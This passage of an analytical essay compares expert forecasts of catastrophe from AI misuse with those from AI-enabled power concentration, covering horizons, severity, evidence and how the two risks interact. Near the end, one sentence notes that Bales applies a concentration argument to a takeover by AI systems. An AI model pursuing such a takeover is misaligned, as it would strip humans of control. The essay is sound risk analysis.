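| Carlier and colleagues (2021): 10% to 12.5% | Misuse of AI | Existential catastrophe | None | AI has led to such a catastrophe | Yes | 75 researchers (median) |
| 2022 forecasting tournament: 3% | Engineered pathogen | Death of 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | None | No | Biorisk experts (median) |
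| 2025 epidemic forecasts: 1.5% | Human-caused epidemic | 100,000 deaths | In 2028 | AI matches top virologists | No | 46 experts (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues: 21.0% | Weapons and cyberattacks | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or an equivalent | By late 2030 | No new AI-specific measures | Yes | Up to 84 experts (mean) |
| Saeri and colleagues: 18.0% | Power centralization | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or an equivalent | By late 2030 | No new AI-specific measures | Yes | Up to 80 experts (mean) |
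| Caplan (2008): 5% | World totalitarian government | Lasts 1,000 years | Begins within 1,000 years | None | No | One economist |
| Clare: below 1% | Stable totalitarianism | Lasts many millennia or forever | About a century | None | No, but AI is part of the calculation | One researcher |
| Davidson (2025): about 10% | Coup in the United States | The coup succeeds | 30 years | None | Yes | One researcher |
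| Forecasting Research Institute (2026): 5% | AI catastrophe of any kind | Death of 10% of humanity within five years | By 2050 | Rapid AI progress | Yes | Expert panel (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute (2026): about 25% | Two more of the ten largest economies turn authoritarian | Democracy score below 4 | By 2040 | Rapid AI progress | No | Expert panel (median) |

Only the two Delphi estimates come close to matching in every column apart from the outcome, and partly different people gave them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked one panel both of its questions and assumed rapid progress in both, but the questions differ in severity, horizon and whether AI has to be a cause. Ord used the same century and severity for every row of his table, but no row isolates either danger. AI Impacts asked the same researchers about both dangers over the same thirty years, but set no severity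 threshold.

It would still be an exaggeration to say that nobody has asked the same people about both dangers with the same threshold and horizon. Delphi participants could claim expertise in several risks, and those who claimed it in both weapons and power centralization could rate both. If the two claims were unrelated, the number of such people was about:

84 × 80 / 272 ≈ 25

Saeri and colleagues report an average for each risk, not for this group. Even if they had reported its answers separately, 25 people would be too few. Individual answers vary by about 28 points. If the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.5, the difference between them also varies by about 28 points, and the margin of error for the average difference is:

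1.96 × 28 / √25 ≈ 11 points

With a correlation of 0.9 the margin would be about 5 points, still more than the gap of 3.

The matching thresholds can also cover very different events. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts were told to use the highest severity level that applied, according to a chart of the results by MIT FutureTech. A cyberattack that left several countries without electricity would therefore count as a catastrophe even if nobody died, and so would a dictatorship in one country if it was also a total surveillance state. This instruction makes the top level easier to reach for both risks, though not necessarily by the same amount.

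### Changing the time horizon

If the risk is the same every year, a probability *p* over *T* years corresponds to a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*). For the two Delphi estimates:

Weapons and cyberattacks: 1 − 0.79^(1/5) ≈ 4.6% a year

Power centralization: 1 − 0.82^(1/5) ≈ 3.9% a year

Over thirty years, the horizon Davidson used, these rates come to about 76% and 70%. The 70% is not comparable to his 10%, because he was estimating a much narrower event and the Delphi experts answered only for the next five years.

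A constant yearly risk is a reasonable first guess for repeated attacks, because many groups could attack, they have new chances each year, and one group's failure doesn't stop the others. The cumulative risk can then keep growing for as long as the means of attack exist.

A shift of power is more likely to happen once or not at all, and Davidson expects most of the danger to fall within a few years. If a small group takes control, it may keep it, so there is no need to estimate the chance of a second takeover.

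The choice of time horizon can decide which danger looks greater. With invented figures, if attacks had a constant risk of 0.2% a year and a takeover had a 10% risk that fell entirely between six and fifteen years from now, attacks would be the greater risk over the next five years, but a takeover would be the greater risk over the next fifteen.

| Time horizon | Catastrophic attack | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
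| 5 years | 1.0% | 0% |
| 30 years | 5.8% | 10% |
| 100 years | 18.1% | 10% |

A five-year survey would miss the takeover completely, a thirty-year survey would rank it first, and a hundred-year survey would rank it second again.

Saeri and colleagues chose five years because a shorter horizon might tie experts too closely to current systems, while ten or fifteen years would add a great deal of uncertainty. Five years is sensible for cyberattacks, which happen every day, but it may exclude most of the danger from power concentration. The cutoff matters less for slower routes to power concentration, such as a few companies growing rich enough to dominate a government, because these could already be under way.

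The constant rate is only an approximation for attacks too, because better models raise the risk and better defences lower it. The biorisk experts in the 2022 tournament, for example, expected the yearly risk from engineered pathogens to peak between 2030 and 2050.

### Weighing severity

Someone who wants to know which danger is worse needs to consider severity as well as probability. The usual method is to multiply them to get the expected harm. With the Delphi estimates, power centralization has the greater expected harm if:

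severity of power centralization / severity of misuse > 21 / 18 ≈ 1.17

A reader who thinks the average catastrophe from power centralization is 20% worse than the average one from weapons and cyberattacks should therefore worry more about power centralization. But this threshold is uncertain because the probabilities are. At the top of the interval for weapons and cyberattacks (27.5%) and the bottom of the interval for power centralization (12.1%), the average power centralization catastrophe would have to be more than 2.3 times as bad. At the opposite ends, it would only have to be more than 0.6 times as bad.

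These ratios are small compared with the disagreement about how bad lock-in would be. Saeri and colleagues compared lock-in to 100 million deaths only as an example of how their scale might go wrong, but the comparison shows how few lock-ins would reverse the order. Suppose lock-in makes up a fraction *q* of the catastrophes from power centralization and is 100 times as bad as a million deaths, while every other catastrophe in either category is exactly as bad as a million deaths. Catastrophes from power centralization are then 1 + 99*q* times as severe on average as those in the other category. This ratio exceeds 1.17, and the order reverses, if *q* is above about 0.17%, or roughly one catastrophe in 600.

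That result depends on counting every misuse catastrophe as a million deaths, but a pandemic could kill far more. If 1% of the misuse catastrophes were also as bad as 100 million deaths, lock-in would have to make up about 1.3% of the power centralization catastrophes to reverse the order. Expected harm depends heavily on the worst cases in each category, but the Delphi scale has no level above "catastrophic" to distinguish them.

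How much weight lock-in deserves depends partly on values. If a pandemic kills a million people who would each have lived another 40 years, 40 million years of life are lost. A dictatorship that rules 100 million people for 50 years affects 5 billion years of life. If each of those years is only 1% worse than it would have been in freedom, the loss equals 50 million years of life, more than the pandemic's. Someone who counts only deaths would give the same dictatorship a severity of zero if it killed nobody.

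### What the estimates rest on

Three kinds of evidence could support these estimates: past cases, arguments about how a catastrophe would happen, and tests of AI systems.

**Past cases.** No AI-assisted attack has killed a million people, and no group has used AI to gain unchecked power over everyone else, so forecasters have to reason from smaller or older events. Many of these are available for cyberattacks. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) mentions the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, which cost £92 million, roughly 1/800 of the $100 billion that counts as a catastrophe in the Delphi study. It also cites leaks of dangerous pathogens from highly secure laboratories. These leaks show that containment can fail, but not that terrorists could make a pathogen or would want to.

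Coups and dictatorships are much more common in history than large biological attacks. They are good evidence that people will try to seize power and that the results can be terrible. But most of them were national, so they are much weaker evidence that anyone could rule the world without a rival. Bales argues that global power has always been divided, even after the Cold War, when other countries and companies could still restrain the United States.

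**Arguments about mechanisms.** There are detailed arguments for how each danger could arise, but the argument for misuse is easier to break into steps that researchers can check. They can measure whether a model answers a virologist's questions or whether a novice with a model can grow a virus. They can't run a similar trial to find out whether replacing half of an army with machines would let a president refuse to leave office.

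Some experts fill this gap by extending a trend. One Delphi expert noted that the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 had roughly quadrupled in five years, and calculated that if this continued for another five, the other companies combined would make up only a quarter of the index. The expert acknowledged that this might be a bubble. Even if it isn't, a company's share price does not show whether courts and voters can still control it. An expert on cyberattacks extended the growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and concluded that by the end of the five years, agents would be able to solve any digital security problem that people can solve now. That trend at least comes from tests of AI systems, but real attackers also face defenders who have AI.

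**Tests of AI systems.** Most of the relevant tests concern misuse. Developers and government institutes have tested whether models can find software vulnerabilities and answer difficult questions about biology. In a paper finished in February 2025, Bales judged from such tests that language models probably did not yet increase the risk of biological weapons much. By April 2025, o3 had matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

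The estimates of power concentration have little comparable support. The closest tests measure persuasion. Bales cites several studies in which text from language models was about as persuasive as text by humans, but he also considers it plausible that disinformation campaigns had so far had little effect on elections. Davidson's 10% might be right, but he could not work out from any test result so far how much to change it.

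### Evidence newer than the 2025 surveys

The Delphi experts gave their last answers in November 2025, before Active Site published its laboratory trial in February 2026. In that trial, language models gave novices no significant advantage. This result should lower estimates of how much the models of mid-2025 helped amateurs make viruses, and the forecasters who saw it slightly lowered their median estimate for a large outbreak.

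The trial does not rule out a moderate effect. Of the 153 novices, about four succeeded with models (5.2%) and about five without them (6.6%). The 95% margin of error for the difference is roughly 7.5 points, so the true effect could be an improvement of about 6 points, which would nearly double the success rate. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training, or about models released since. It gives little reason to change the Delphi study's 21.0% figure, because the published comments on that category are mostly about cyberattacks.

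Developers' safety decisions are another source of newer evidence. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists were alarmed by Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. If they are right, estimates of what terrorists or criminals could do with such a model should go up. But withholding the model also keeps it away from them, at least until a rival releases something similar or somebody steals it, so the overall effect on the probability of misuse is unclear.

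The same decision is a clearer reason to raise estimates of power concentration. A company that keeps its most capable model to itself has capabilities that nobody outside can match, which Davidson calls exclusive access. The increase should be small, because having a better model is still far from controlling a country. The US order in June 2026 that suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models is harder to interpret. It showed that a government could still restrain a leading AI company, but also that one government could decide who worldwide may use the most advanced systems.

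The newest cybercrime figures should raise an estimate of catastrophe only for someone who adds up all losses over the period. Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion in 2025. Even without further growth, that would come to about $105 billion over five years, more than the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe. However, many of these losses come from fraud, which the study puts in a separate category, and the total does not show how much of the crime involved AI.

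The democracy indexes for 2025 give conflicting results on whether democracy is still declining, and they do not isolate AI's effect. They give little reason to raise or lower an estimate of AI-enabled power concentration.

### Facts, definitions and values

People who give different numbers may expect different events, mean different things by the same words, or care about different outcomes. The table compares the size of these differences where the data make this possible.

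| Kind of difference | Comparison | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Sceptical and concerned forecasters, on an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 with one definition | 0.12% and 20%, a factor of about 170 |
| Facts | Superforecasters and biorisk experts, on an engineered pathogen that kills 10% of humanity by 2100 | 0.8% and 3%, a factor of about 4 |
| Definitions | One panel's medians for AI harm by 2050: at least 50 deaths or $100 billion, and the death of 10% of humanity | 62% and 2%, a factor of 31 |
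| Definitions | One group's medians for an engineered pandemic before 2100: a million deaths, and human extinction | 30% and 2%, a factor of 15 |
| Values | Lock-in as bad as one million deaths, or as bad as 100 million | A factor of 100 in severity, none in probability |

The comparisons of definitions use estimates from the same people, so they show how much two forecasters' estimates could differ if they agreed about the future but had different events in mind. This often happens with "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use the term only for human extinction, while others include less extreme outcomes.

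The definition of misuse alone can determine whether misuse or power concentration ranks as more likely. An overview by the Center on Long-Term Risk uses "misuse risks" for existential risks from advanced AI that are due to human decisions and actions, as opposed to those from AI that acts autonomously. Under that definition, a permanent dictatorship built with AI is a case of misuse, so it cannot be more likely than misuse as a whole. Someone who uses "misuse" only for terrorism could consider such a dictatorship more likely than misuse while expecting the same events.

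Forecasters also need to define what they are comparing AI's harm with. One Delphi expert discussed a statistical formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so that they miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all of those deaths, or only the deaths beyond those that would occur with the most plausible alternative, such as an expensive blood test that many of the same patients might not get. The same question applies to misuse. If AI helps with eight terrorist attacks, but six of them would have happened anyway, a forecaster could reasonably report either the eight attacks that involved AI or the two that would not have happened without it.

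Disagreements about facts should shrink as evidence comes in, though months of debate between forecasters barely reduced them. Better wording could remove many disagreements about definitions, but neither evidence nor wording would help resolve disagreements about values. Saeri and colleagues similarly think better evidence could in principle settle who is exposed to each risk, but not who should be responsible for it, because that depends on where people think liability belongs.

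These kinds of disagreement cannot always be separated. Davidson's and Clare's estimates could differ only because they cover different events, but Davidson may also expect less resistance than Clare does. Neither has published an estimate for the other's event, so the size of any factual disagreement between them is unknown.

### When one danger feeds the other

The comparisons so far treat misuse and power concentration as separate events, but one could help to cause the other. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, examines how harms from AI might combine into what he calls a polycrisis. In his model, AI causes several harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, new weapons, unemployment, and greater concentration of wealth and power. These harms interact and do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. The combined damage then causes or amounts to an existential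 catastrophe.

Bales assumes that the world starts with many centres of power, and that change is slow enough for people to keep up, at least with the help of AI tools. The crisis can still lead to extreme power concentration. Davidson's scenarios, by contrast, mostly depend on very advanced AI giving a few people a sudden advantage.

The main interaction is that some harms make society worse at dealing with the others. Bales describes four ways this could happen:

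- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, and ambitious people who cannot join the elite may try to overthrow it.
- Repeated attacks and accidents use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in Britain's health service.
- Rich people can protect themselves from much of the damage, so those with the most power to act have less reason to.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong and what to do about it.

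Misuse could lead to power concentration by weakening governments. A government worn out by AI-assisted attacks, and whose citizens no longer agree on basic facts, would find it harder to break up a monopoly or prevent a coup. Bales adds that a weakened state may fall to an authoritarian coup and then become much stronger under its new rulers.

Concentrated power may also be easier to seize, because one successful strike captures more of it. Bales mentions a theory that this helped the Spanish conquer large parts of South America, where power was concentrated, but not North America, where it was spread out. He is discussing a takeover by AI systems, but the reasoning applies equally to human plotters.

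The interactions could also reduce the danger. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, and that AI might strengthen cyber defences or make governments more effective. He sets these possibilities aside to examine how things could go badly wrong. He gives no probabilities and claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve more study. His paper gives good reason to doubt that the two dangers are independent, but it cannot show how strongly they are connected.

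The connection makes the Delphi estimates harder to combine. If the two catastrophes never happened together, the chance of at least one would be 21% + 18% = 39%. If they were independent, it would be about 35%. If power centralization became catastrophic only when misuse did too, it would be 21%.

Other Delphi categories overlap with both. MIT Sloan describes competitive dynamics as a condition that can intensify other risks, not as a single harmful use of AI, so the same cyberattack could raise the estimates for weapons and for competitive dynamics. Lock-in can also count toward categories other than power centralization. One expert gave a 10% chance of catastrophe to loss of human agency, a separate category, partly because of "value lock-in". According to the study's supplement, the risk categories were meant to be mutually exclusive. But according to a footnote in the paper, each risk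 was placed in the most relevant category without treating the categories as mutually exclusive.

Bales notes that anyone who divides up the blame for interacting harms has to take care not to count some of them twice, but he does not propose a method. An example with the Delphi percentages shows the difficulty. Suppose a catastrophe from misuse would raise the chance of one from power centralization to 40%. For the overall chance to stay at 18%, the chance without a misuse catastrophe must be about 12%:

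0.21 × 0.40 + 0.79 × 0.12 ≈ 0.18

Preventing every misuse catastrophe would then also cut the risk from power centralization by about six points, from 18% to 12%. An analyst could reasonably count those six points under misuse, because misuse started the chain of events, or under power centralization, because the final harm occurred there, but not under both. Counting them only under misuse would widen the gap between the two risks from 3 points to about 15. The gap could close or reverse if the influence ran the other way, for example if rulers with unchecked power were more likely to use AI weapons against their own people.
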